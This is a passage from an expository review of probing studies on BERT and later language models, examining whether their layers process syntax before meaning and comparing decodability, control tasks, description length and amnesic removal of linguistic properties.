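Two further experiments by Jawahar and colleagues make it harder to say which layers hold syntax. In one, they used an algorithm to sort the vectors of several thousand short spans, most of them phrases, into ten clusters without labels. The clusters matched the types of phrase best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and the score stayed below 0.2 from layer 7 onwards. By this measure, phrase information is strongest in the lowest layers, whereas the test for top-level phrases finds it strongest in the middle layers.

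The other experiment tested subject-verb agreement. The researchers masked a verb and trained a classifier to predict from the vector at that position whether the verb was singular or plural. The task was harder when more nouns of the opposite number stood between subject and verb, as "cabinet" does in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". With no such nouns, accuracy was 91% at layer 1 and rose only to 96% at layer 8. With one, it rose from 40% at layer 1 to 76% at layer 8. With four, when the subject was 13 words away on average, it started at 20% and peaked at 49% at layer 9, which is no better than guessing. The low scores at layer 1 would be expected if the classifier relied mostly on nearby nouns. The same grammatical property can therefore be available in early layers for easy sentences and only much later for hard ones, so the depth of a task depends partly on which sentences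 the researchers use.

### From the scores to the claim

These results show that BERT performs the classical steps in the classical order only if one accepts five premises.

1. If a probe does better with BERT's contextual vectors than with the embeddings alone, BERT's layers have made information about the label available. This is well supported, at least for edge probing, where the rest of the sentence can reach the classifier only through BERT. Tenney and colleagues caution that the reverse doesn't hold, since a probe can fail to find information that is there.

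2. The depth scores locate the layers that make the information available. This is reasonable for syntax in the Tenney and colleagues data. It's doubtful for relations and proto-roles, where an average layer doesn't correspond to any particular place in the network.

3. Averaged over many sentences, the depths follow the pipeline order. The expected layers support this directly, at least for English text and the two sizes of BERT. Jawahar and colleagues end by asking whether their own findings would carry over to noisier text, such as posts by internet users, and to languages with freer word order.

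4. The layers that make a label available do so by carrying out the corresponding analysis. Neither study tests this, and the wording of the pipeline paper shifts on the point. In an earlier version of the abstract, Tenney and colleagues say that they explore "the computation performed at each layer". In the published abstract Tenney and colleagues set out to measure where in the network the information is, which is more careful, but they still refer to regions "responsible for each step". Their own explanation of the early gains is a reason for doubt. If a probe gets a semantic role right at layer 2 because of a shallow statistical cue, BERT need not have analysed the roles in that sentence by then.

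5. The later analyses use the results of the earlier ones. This is what makes a chain of programs a pipeline, and neither study has an experiment that bears on it. Tasks that had nothing to do with each other would still line up in some order if they needed different amounts of context, which is how Peters and colleagues had explained the order in the first place. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reaffirmed the measurements on the 12-layer model and rejected the pipeline interpretation on similar grounds. Because probing alone can't settle questions of use, Tenney and colleagues recommend combining it with studies of the model's behaviour.

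## Whether the pipeline order survives re-analysis

The 2019 studies ranked the tasks by comparing scores, without testing the ranking statistically. Later researchers ran such tests and repeated the experiments with other probes, languages and models. They also looked for explanations other than a progression from grammar to meaning. Tasks differ in difficulty, in how widely their information is spread over the layers and in how far apart the relevant words are, and any of these differences could produce a similar order.

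### Correlations with the pipeline order

Niu and colleagues put the eight edge probing tasks in pipeline order, with proto-roles and relation classification at the end. They then used Pearson's r to calculate how closely three measurements of the 24-layer BERT followed that order. Pearson's r is 1 or −1 when two quantities lie on a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if the two quantities were unrelated.

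| Measurement | r with pipeline order | p |
|---|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 |
| Center of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 |
| Concentration of the gains (K) | −0.869 | 0.005 |

The center of gravity appears to give the pipeline its weakest support, but much of that weakness comes from proto-roles and relations, the last two tasks in the ranking, which the headline order leaves out. Their mixing weights are close to uniform, and uniform weights would put the center at layer 12 for any task. Tenney and colleagues measured centers of 12.7 for proto-roles and 12.8 for relations, near the middle of the network. Over the six tasks that the claim names, the correlation rises to 0.87.

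Tagging and coreference account for most of that figure. Tagging has the lowest center of the six, at 11.7, and coreference has the highest, at 15.8. The other four span 0.7 of a layer and are out of order: constituents at 13.1, entities at 13.2, semantic roles at 13.6 and dependencies at 13.8.

With only eight tasks, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the center-of-gravity correlation runs from roughly −0.50 to 0.84, which is too wide to show that the centers are unrelated to the pipeline order. The two depth scores also don't have to agree, and Tenney and colleagues present them as complementary.

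The correlation with concentration is harder to answer. K is high when a few layers supply most of the gain, so the negative correlation means that tasks later in the pipeline have more widely spread gains. Niu and colleagues point out that every task's largest gain comes in one of the first four layers, and for six of the eight tasks it comes in layer 1. A task that gets a late expected layer by improving for longer is also less concentrated, so the expected layer and K are almost two descriptions of the same curve, and these data can't show which of them explains the order. Difficulty is hard to separate from them too, because harder tasks tend to have more widely spread gains (r = −0.879, p = 0.004), although the paper doesn't explain how it scored difficulty.

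Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit another account equally well, in which "stripes" of surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. In a pipeline, gains on semantic tasks should start later than gains on the other tasks, whereas with stripes all the gains should start together and end at different depths. The large gains at layer 1 fit the stripes better, but they are weak evidence because the shallow cues described earlier would produce them regardless of what the upper layers did.

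Another of their calculations avoids averaging layer numbers. For each task, they ranked the 24 layers by size of gain and measured how closely that ranking followed the order of the layers. The results correlate with the pipeline order at −0.793 (p = 0.02). The negative sign means that later tasks have relatively more of their large gains in upper layers. This supports the pipeline, though less strongly than the expected layer does. Over the six named tasks, the correlation is about −0.70, which is not statistically significant with six data points.

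### Syntax and meaning in whole-sentence tests

Niu and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the ten sentence tests of Jawahar and colleagues follow the order surface, syntax, meaning. Tau is the number of pairs of tests in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, scaled to between −1 and 1 with an allowance for ties. When each test is assigned to the layer where it scores best, tau is 0.596. Without the two surface tests, it is 0.269.

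Both surface tests peak at lower layers than the other eight tests, so all 16 pairs they form with those tests are in the right order. Leaving them out lowers tau because only eight of the remaining 15 pairs, each with one syntactic and one semantic test, are in the right order. Three are reversed and four are tied. Niu and colleagues also assigned each test a different layer, choosing the assignment with the highest combined accuracy. Tau was then 0.455 for all ten tests and 0.049 without the surface tests, with eight of the syntactic-semantic pairs in the right order and seven reversed.

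However, the lower figures depend on which tests count as semantic. Tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical, and moving them to the syntactic group raises tau for the best layers from 0.269 to 0.60, with no reversed pairs. But that leaves only two semantic tests, and 3 of the 28 ways to pick two from the eight syntactic and semantic tests would do as well, so the higher tau isn't good evidence for the pipeline either. The ten tests are too few, and their labels too debatable, to settle whether syntax comes before meaning.

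Niu and colleagues then built a new probe, GridLoc, and ran it on the same ten tests. At each layer, a small recurrent network takes the vectors of all the tokens as input and assigns each token a weight. The weighted sum becomes the vector for that layer. A second set of weights combines the layers into a single vector, and a classifier predicts the label from it. GridLoc calculates new weights for each sentence, whereas the original BERT study used the same mixing weights for every sentence. GridLoc's weights therefore show which tokens and layers the probe uses for a particular sentence.

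Niu and colleagues trained the probe with 20 random seeds and recorded its results after each of 30 epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 600 results for each test. Tau was 0.503 for all the tests and 0.134 for the syntactic and semantic ones alone. The 600 results make the estimated layer for each test more certain, but there are still only ten tests. In one run they show, the layer weights didn't settle until about epoch 15, so some of the results probably come from probes that weren't fully trained.

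The layer with the most weight also varied from sentence to sentence, with a standard deviation of 0.6 layers for tree depth and 2.4 for tense. Some of this variation comes from the probe rather than BERT, since the standard deviation on the test for disturbed word order was 2.16 layers with one random seed and 0.78 with another.

Token positions were much more stable. In nine of the ten tests, GridLoc usually gave the most weight to the same token at every layer, and that token made linguistic sense, such as the verb for tense or the conjunction for swapped clauses.

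Tree depth was the exception, because the heavily weighted token changed from layer to layer. Prepositions got their highest weight at layer 3.2 on average, verbs at 5.0 and nouns at 7.3. The labels in this test give only the depth of a tree, so the probe can't have learned parts of speech from them. Niu and colleagues take this as evidence that BERT itself distinguishes parts of speech, and that a single step of the pipeline spans several layers. They admit that it is unclear how this helps calculate tree depth. The link between part of speech and layer is only moderate, with no correlation above 0.48. A probe could also recognize prepositions such as "of" and "at" from their embeddings without any grammatical analysis.

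GridLoc doesn't directly contradict the edge probing results, because it has not been applied to those tasks. Its layer and token weights are a form of attention, and researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Niu and colleagues acknowledge the dispute but consider the weights a good indicator of which features matter. As with mixing weights, though, even when one layer gets a high weight, another might have served the probe nearly as well.

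### The distance between the words

Tasks also differ in how much text they cover, which Slobodkin and colleagues measured from the start of the first span to the end of the last. In "Marguerite lost her keys in Toronto", the entity "Toronto" covers one token, the dependency between "Marguerite" and "lost" covers two, and the coreference between "Marguerite" and "her" covers three. In longer texts, a pronoun may be many words away from its noun, while names stay short. If BERT needs more layers to connect distant words, coreference will have a late expected layer even if identifying what a pronoun refers to does not in itself require many layers.

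The researchers tested this on the 12-layer BERT with every edge probing task except tagging. As they included longer examples, the expected layer rose for coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relations. They then grouped the examples by length, from up to two tokens to nine or more, and calculated an expected layer for each group.

An invented example shows how length can reverse an order. Suppose two tasks have these expected layers:

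| Task | Short examples | Long examples | Share of long examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 7 | 75% | 6 |
| Entities | 4 | 8 | 25% | 5 |

Dependencies come one layer earlier than entities at either length, but one layer later overall, because more of their examples are long. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. (The averages assume that the layers add the same total F1 for short and long examples. Otherwise the group with more to gain would count for more.)

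To remove the effect, Slobodkin and colleagues gave both tasks the same mixture of lengths. If $E(c, t)$ is the expected layer of task $t$ for length group $c$, and $P(c \mid t_1)$ is the share of task $t_1$'s examples in that group, the corrected difference is

$$\sum_c \left[E(c, t_2) - E(c, t_1)\right] P(c \mid t_1)$$

With dependencies as $t_1$ and entities as $t_2$, the corrected difference is (4 − 3) × 0.25 + (8 − 7) × 0.75 = 1, while the uncorrected difference is 5 − 6 = −1. In the real data, the correction reduced the gap between one pair of tasks by 86%, or 0.73 layers. It widened the gap between another pair from almost zero to more than one layer, and it reversed the order of some pairs.

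Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities in every length group, but a higher one when all the dependencies were long and all the entities were three to five tokens. Constituents and semantic roles showed the same pattern, with constituents earlier in every group. Controlling for length therefore supports the pipeline order for these two pairs, but it also undermines the evidence from uncontrolled averages, because mixing lengths reversed the order in both cases.

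Slobodkin and colleagues could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks by varying the mixture for each task separately. That is a lot for a claim about a single order, but the measurements still exclude 96% of the 5,040 possible rankings. Many of the 196 also require extreme samples, such as one in which every coreference link is very short.

Their measure of length also leaves out context in tasks with one span, because it counts only the tokens inside the span. The "toronto" in the sentence about the playoffs has a length of one, although the probe has to use other words to identify it as a team.

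Whether to control for length depends on what the order is supposed to show. Long distances between mentions are part of the task if the goal is to find where coreference becomes available in ordinary text, but they confound the claim that BERT handles coreference late because it is semantic. The original interpretation was closer to that claim.

### Where the information first appears

Kunz and Kuhlmann argue that a task's place in a pipeline should be where its information is added. In hand-built software, the tagger is the program that adds the tags, even if many later programs read them. The result of their comparison of usual and unusual tags, described earlier, reversed when they looked for the largest gain instead of the best layer. They ran a second comparison on the same seven BERT models, using a probe to locate a word's parent (the word it depends on) or grandparent (the parent's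 parent). In "Marguerite lost her keys", the parent of "her" is "keys" and its grandparent is "lost".

Grandparents should come later, because finding them takes two steps. The best layer was 6.1 on average for parents and 6.7 for grandparents, but the largest gain came at layer 2.1 for both. A finer measure is the share of all the gains that the first layers supply. These are the averages over the seven models:

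| Property | Layer 1 | Layers 1–2 | Layers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual tags | 24% | 54% | 76% |
| Unusual tags | 35% | 62% | 77% |
| Parents | 20% | 47% | 67% |
| Grandparents | 16% | 40% | 61% |

By this measure, parents come before grandparents, and both come after tags, as the pipeline predicts. However, Kunz and Kuhlmann compare only the tasks within each pair, because the two pairs are built differently. The order also varies between models. In the Hebrew model, the first three layers supply 51% of the gains for grandparents but 27% for parents. The models differ in training data as well as language, so the study can't isolate the cause of this variation.

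The more important result is that most of the gains come early. On average, a quarter of the layers supply more than 60% of the gains for every property, including one that should require two steps of syntax. Kunz and Kuhlmann infer that the most helpful features are surprisingly shallow, which fits the large early gains in the edge probing data.

### Other languages and training tasks

De Vries and colleagues ran the most direct replication in another language, testing four tasks on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, and found roughly the English order. They summarize that order as tags, entities, dependencies and coreference, whereas the published abstract of the English study puts entities after dependencies. The mixing weights for all four tasks peaked between layers 5 and 9. They always peaked earlier in the multilingual model than in the Dutch one, perhaps because the multilingual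 model has a large shared vocabulary and so has to start turning its vectors back into particular tokens sooner.

They also compared results for individual part-of-speech tags. Each model had 13 probes, one per layer, and for 85% of the test words all 26 probes chose the right tag. On the remaining 1,720 words, the pattern across layers depended on the tag. Scores for closed classes such as pronouns improved for about six layers and then stayed level, except for a slight decline for subordinating conjunctions (words like "because"). Scores for nouns peaked early, while those for verbs kept improving for longer. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify towards the top layers. For some words, the predicted tag changed from right to wrong and back. The Dutch model's probes, for example, identified the adjective "Duitstalig" (German-speaking) correctly in the early layers, mistook it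 for a proper noun in most layers from 4 to 9, and then got it right again. Assigning part-of-speech tagging to a single layer averages over these differences, much as Niu and colleagues inferred from tree depth.

Fayyaz and colleagues kept the language the same and changed the training task. They compared BERT with XLNet, which predicts the tokens of a text in random order, and ELECTRA, which judges whether each token is original or a replacement from a smaller model. All three had 12 layers. Their probe score, compression, rewards a classifier for learning a task from little data as well as for being accurate. It compares the number of bits needed to transmit the labels without a classifier to the number needed with one:

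$$c = \frac{N \log_2 K}{\text{MDL}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $K$ is the number of possible labels (not the concentration measure), and MDL, the minimum description length, is the cost in bits when a classifier learns from the data as it goes. A score of 1 means that the vectors don't help. These are the layers with the highest compression:

| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
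| Dependencies | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| Named entities | 9 | 4 | 6 |
| Semantic roles | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Coreference | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Relations | 9 | 10 | 8 |

In all three models, semantic roles peak before dependencies, the reverse of the pipeline order. The gaps are small, and some curves are nearly flat. BERT's compression for roles, for instance, is 13.94 at layer 7 and 13.88 at layer 8. The peak for entities varies most across the models, from layer 4 in XLNet to layer 9 in BERT. Coreference peaks last of the four classical steps in XLNet and ELECTRA and ties with entities for last in BERT.

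On average, linguistic information appears in earlier layers in XLNet than in BERT, and in later layers in ELECTRA. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the training task explains the difference. BERT and XLNet have to recover specific tokens at the final layer, which may displace more abstract information in the upper layers, whereas ELECTRA needs context through its last layer to detect replaced tokens. The three models also differ in other ways, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

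BERT may also spread its information unusually widely across its layers. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) selected the neurons most useful for each of several linguistic tasks and counted how many came from each layer. They came from every layer in BERT but from fewer layers in the other models. The BERT result is what the stripes picture predicts, and it suggests that BERT was a poor model in which to look for a separate layer for each task.

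### Which parts of the order hold

Surface information comes first in every version of the sentence tests, and this part of the order has the best support. Parts of speech come early relative to the other tasks, by both depth scores in English and by the share of early gains in seven languages. However, neither the length-controlled study nor the comparison with XLNet and ELECTRA tested parts of speech. Coreference comes late by both depth scores and in all three models that Fayyaz and colleagues compared, but some of its depth is due to distance.

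The order of the steps in between is much less certain. Constituents precede semantic roles at every length, and dependencies precede entities once length is controlled. But dependencies come after both entities and roles when measured by center of gravity, and the best layers for entities depend heavily on the model. *Syntax Representation in Word Embeddings and Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, concludes that the middle layers of BERT, multilingual BERT and GPT-2 contain the most syntax. Semantic tests often peak there too, so this finding doesn't show that syntax comes before meaning. *Echoes of BERT* examines the question in newer models, where a coarse order from surface features to coreference would be easier to confirm than the full sequence in the original abstract.

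## Decodable, computed and used

Saying that layer 8 of a model "does syntax" can mean that a probe can decode syntactic labels from the vectors at layer 8, that layer 8 is where those labels first become easy to decode, or that later layers use the syntactic information they get from layer 8. People who say that a layer computes a property usually mean that it makes the property easier to decode, and they often imply that a later part of the model uses the result. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

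Phrase boundaries seem to be decodable from the last layer of the 12-layer BERT, but not computed or used there. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) could use a linear probe to determine with 85% accuracy whether a word starts a phrase, yet BERT predicted words just as well after they removed that information. The clustering experiment by Jawahar and colleagues had found phrase information strongest at layer 1, so it probably first becomes easy to decode before the last layer.

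A layer can also make a property easier to decode even when nothing in the model uses it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept ELMo's trained word vectors but randomized all the weights above them. A probe labelled dependencies with 80.9% accuracy from the word vectors and 90.3% from the first random layer, compared with 94.0% from the first trained layer. Random weights still mix information about other words into each word's representation, but no part of that model had learned to use it.

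It is harder to show that a model uses information that a probe cannot easily decode. When BERT fills in a masked word, removing part-of-speech information is especially harmful around layer 3, although a probe can recover that information accurately only towards the last layers. Some of it must be decodable at layer 3, because the removal method can only find what a linear classifier can read. In a more extreme, hypothetical case, two entries of a noun's vector are each 1 or −1, and the noun is plural when they are equal. A linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, but the next MLP block could compare the entries and use the result to choose a verb.

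### What a layer can add

A model calculates all its vectors from the input, so no layer can add information about the sentence. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, built an argument about probing on this fact. They measure what a vector $R$ reveals about a label $T$ by mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

which is the entropy of the label minus the entropy that remains once the vector is known. If $S$ is the sentence and $f(S)$ its vectors, a standard theorem called the data-processing inequality gives $I(T;S) \geq I(T;f(S))$. Processing can lose information but can't create it.

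For BERT, they argue, nothing is lost either. There are only countably many sentences and uncountably many possible vectors, so two sentences will almost never get exactly the same ones. In principle, then, one could work back from the vectors to the sentence, and applying the inequality to that reverse step gives $I(T;f(S)) \geq I(T;S)$. The two quantities must be equal. (The argument ignores the limited precision of numbers in a computer.)

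A single position is slightly different, because the layer 0 vector at "her" contains only the word and its position, so the first attention block can add information. But if the vector after layer 1 is already unique to the sentence, later layers can't add any more. An ideal edge probe would then score the same at every layer from 1 to 24, and the mixing weights would be arbitrary. All the gain would fall at layer 1, so every task that needs context would have an expected layer of 1. The depths that Tenney and colleagues found differ between tasks only because real probes have limited size and training data, so depth scores measure how easily a particular kind of probe can extract a property.

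Probe scores are still useful because the model's next layer, like a real probe, is limited and may be unable to use information that only an ideal probe could extract. But the scores depend on the choice of probe, and information that a probe extracts easily may not be easy for an attention head to use.

Pimentel and colleagues also concluded that the most accurate probe, however large, gives the best estimate of mutual information, because any real probe underestimates it. They tried this on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, training 50 probes for each estimate and keeping the best one. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors. BERT's vectors can't contain less information about parts of speech than fixed vectors for the same words, since each BERT vector determines its word. In six languages, however, the estimate for BERT was lower, by as much as 0.13 bits in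 Turkish, so even the best of 50 probes had failed to extract some of the information.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, wanted to know how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it the same in all contexts, so that "lost" might have tag 12 in every sentence. Because the tags are meaningless, the only way to predict them is to recognize the word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. These are some of their results for ELMo, in percent:

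| Vectors | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Layer 1 | One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Layer 1 | One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe with 1,000 neurons scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real tags and more than 21 points higher on the random ones, so its extra size mostly helped it memorize.

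Tagging probes are more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses it to predict the tag. This could explain part of the early peak for tagging that Peters and colleagues found when they compared single layers. The cumulative probes used on BERT are less affected because they always have access to layer 0.

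Pimentel and colleagues criticize control tasks because the perfect "probe" for random tags is a lookup table with nothing to learn, so maximizing selectivity means choosing a probe that is bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorizing words, which is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn the random tags. A probe based on prompting reached 74.5% on them, which would make it the least selective probe in that study, although another test in the study suggested the opposite.

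Researchers still use the idea, adapting the random labels to the shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes two decoder models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, in a setting where a probe could guess the label from a vector's position in a chain of reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

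### Description length

Voita and Titov instead measure how much effort it takes to reach a given accuracy. In their framing, Alice has the vectors and their labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice has to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can train a probe and use its predictions to shorten the message, but then Bob needs the probe too. The description length is the number of bits for the labels, given the probe's predictions, plus the number of bits for the probe. If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes one bit, and at a probability of 0.99 it takes about 0.014. Without a probe, sending a label that could be any of 45 tags would take 5.5 bits.

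The message length can reflect the probe's complexity in two ways. With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights, using fewer bits for weights whose exact values don't matter. With the online code, she never sends the weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, then she and Bob both train the same probe on them, and she uses it to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat this until Bob has all the labels. If the vectors encode the labels in a simple way, the early probes already predict well and the message stays short. Fayyaz and colleagues used this kind of code to calculate compression scores for BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA.

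Voita and Titov found that a probe on ELMo's word vectors predicted random tags with 96.3% accuracy and real tags with 93.7%, which makes the meaningless tags look better encoded. But with the variational code, the description length was 267 kilobits for the random tags and 163 for the real ones. Across the ten probe designs they tried, accuracy favoured the random tags in eight, while description length favoured the real tags in all ten.

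Description length also helps explain why selectivity is higher in ELMo's layer 2 than in layer 1. Real tags take 85 kilobits to encode from layer 1 and 103 from layer 2, while random tags take 470 and 612. Both are harder to extract from layer 2, the random tags much more so. Layer 2 therefore seems to have higher selectivity because word identity is harder to read there, not because it represents parts of speech better. Selectivity can rise for either reason, so layers can't be ranked by it without also looking at the two accuracies it is calculated from.

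### Properties that a model doesn't need

These refinements don't show whether a model uses what the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this by training models on a task for which a property was useless. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one version, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the answer. They then probed the models for tense, using other sentences.

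The probe was right 82.2% of the time for a model that adds up word vectors, and 82.4% for the same model trained on an equally large sample with mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. Three recurrent models gave similar results, as did tests of whether the subject and the object were singular or plural.

Much of this information came from pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, accuracy for tense fell to about 61% in the simple model, but it was still no lower for the model that couldn't use tense. They also built an artificial task in which a model had to decide whether two strings of letters started with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at random into half of the strings. It had no bearing on the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. Models with smaller vectors kept less of this useless information. None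 of the models were transformers, but a transformer's residual stream carries earlier content forward by default, so it seems at least as likely to keep information that no later layer needs.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) reverse the direction of probing to measure how much of a model's vector a property accounts for. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the vector from a list of known features of the word. They measure the share of the variation in the vectors that the regression fails to explain, then drop one group of features and measure how much that share rises. Probing for parts of speech can't easily separate grammar from word identity, but this regression includes both, so dropping one shows only what it explains beyond the other.

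For BERT, dropping the syntactic features increased the unexplained share at every layer, so syntax contributes something that fixed word vectors don't. Dropping the word vectors increased it more, but that comparison is less secure because the word vectors had 100 dimensions and the syntactic features were a smaller set. When Shen and colleagues cut the word vectors to 25 dimensions in a speech model, the vectors kept only about 57% of their contribution.

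The gap between decoding and encoding was clearest in a speech model fine-tuned to identify speakers. Speech sounds could still be decoded from its top layers well above the baseline, but they explained almost none of the variation in those layers. Measuring explained variation doesn't test whether the model uses the information either, since a model could depend heavily on a small part of its vectors.

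### Removing a property

Elazar and colleagues tested use directly, by removing a property from BERT's vectors and checking whether the model got worse at predicting words. To remove a property, they trained a linear classifier to detect it and then took away the part of each vector that the classifier relied on. For a single direction $w$, the new vector is

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

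If $w$ is (3, 4) and $h$ is (2, 1), then $h'$ is (0.8, −0.6), and the classifier's output $w \cdot h'$ is zero. A new classifier may still find the property in other directions, so they repeated the process until no linear classifier scored more than one point above always guessing the most common label. This method is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Each round removes about as many of the 768 directions as the property has labels.

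These results are for the last layer when BERT can see the word it has to predict. Before any removal, it predicted the word correctly about 94% of the time.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
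| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between probe accuracy and the harm from removing a property (about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87), and concluded that good probing results don't imply use. But raw accuracy is a poor basis for that comparison, because a probe for named entities can get 86% by always giving the most common label. Subtracting the score for this kind of guessing from each accuracy changes the rank correlation with harm to 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either figure, and the harm also tends to grow with the number of directions removed. Phrase boundaries are better evidence that good probing results don't imply use, because the probe beats guessing by about 25 points on both phrase starts and phrase ends, and removing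 either does no harm.

The harm also varied by type of word. When the word was masked, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut accuracy from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT then often predicted a noun or verb where a function word belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and".

### Does removal damage more than the target?

Removing 738 of a vector's 768 directions probably removes more than dependency labels. Elazar and colleagues checked for this in two ways. They removed the same number of random directions, which did less damage for every property except phrase boundaries. They also gave the correct labels back to the model and retrained its output step. This fully restored accuracy for most properties but only to 74% for dependencies, so the removal had also taken out other information.

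Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties with INLP and two more precise methods. Mean projection takes the average vector of the words with a given label, subtracts the average of all the others, and removes only that direction. LEACE also removes a small number of directions, with a proof that no linear information about the property remains. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing as many random directions:

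| Method | Dependency label | Part of speech, 45 tags | Part of speech, 12 tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the objection is right about the original method, but it doesn't overturn the conclusion. For the finer tags, mean projection removed only 45 directions and still lowered accuracy by 29 points, while removing 45 random directions barely changed it. With either of the newer methods, giving back the correct labels restored accuracy to about 97%. BERT uses parts of speech and dependencies at its last layer, but much less than the first results suggested.

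Two other studies support the newer methods. *LEACE* (2023) reports that removing part-of-speech information made every decoder model it tested much worse at predicting the next token, while removing a random subspace had little or no effect. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) checked for side effects in translation models and found that removing syntax with LEACE only slightly reduced their ability to translate single words. Neither result rules out damage to properties that correlate with the removed one in ordinary text, such as a word's usual position in the sentence.

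Another approach is to change a property instead of deleting it. Rocchetti and Ferrara's *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models* describes experiments that move the vector for a singular noun such as "cat" to the plural side of the directions INLP finds. If the model then prefers "are" to "is", it was using the noun's number. General damage is a less likely explanation for such a specific change. Activation patching, which copies vectors from one run of a model into another, follows similar logic.

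### Removal at each layer

Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. When the word was masked, part-of-speech information mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12, entities at layer 4, and phrase boundaries at layers 5 to 7. Apart from layer 12, this order is roughly a pipeline, although entities come before phrases.

By contrast, when the word was visible, removing the 12 part-of-speech tags did the most harm at layer 11, where it lowered performance by 41 points more than removing random directions. Yet a probe could recover the tags with over 80% accuracy at every layer. Entities also mattered most at layer 11. Tenney and colleagues had probed BERT with the words visible, so this is the fairer comparison with their order, and it places the main use of parts of speech near the end of the network rather than the beginning.

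However, later layers can rebuild information removed from an earlier one. When the word was visible, removing part-of-speech information from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points for removal from higher layers. Early removal might therefore do little harm even if the early layers normally use the information. When the word was masked, later layers recovered much less. After removal at layer 2, probes on later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, while always guessing the most common tag gives 32%. Recovery is probably easier with a visible word because the word itself is a strong clue to its part of speech. All these layer-by-layer results come from INLP, so the size of the effects is less reliable than the contrast between masked and visible words.

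## Whether decoder models show the same linguistic order

Most of the models in the last three sections were encoders. The broadest test of the order in newer models is *Echoes of BERT*, an October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper on inflection. It covers 25 models and eight linguistic tasks and reports that syntax appears early, semantics and named entities in the middle, and discourse late. That is roughly the BERT order, in three broad steps instead of five. The July 2026 version covers only word identity and inflection, so the eight-task result appears only in the 2025 version. The results for these two properties don't look much like a pipeline.

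### Word identity and inflection

Li and Subramani trained probes to predict a word's lemma (its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked") and its inflection (such as past tense) from the residual stream after each layer, using sentences in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Of their 25 models, 21 are decoders, with 124 million to 8 billion parameters.

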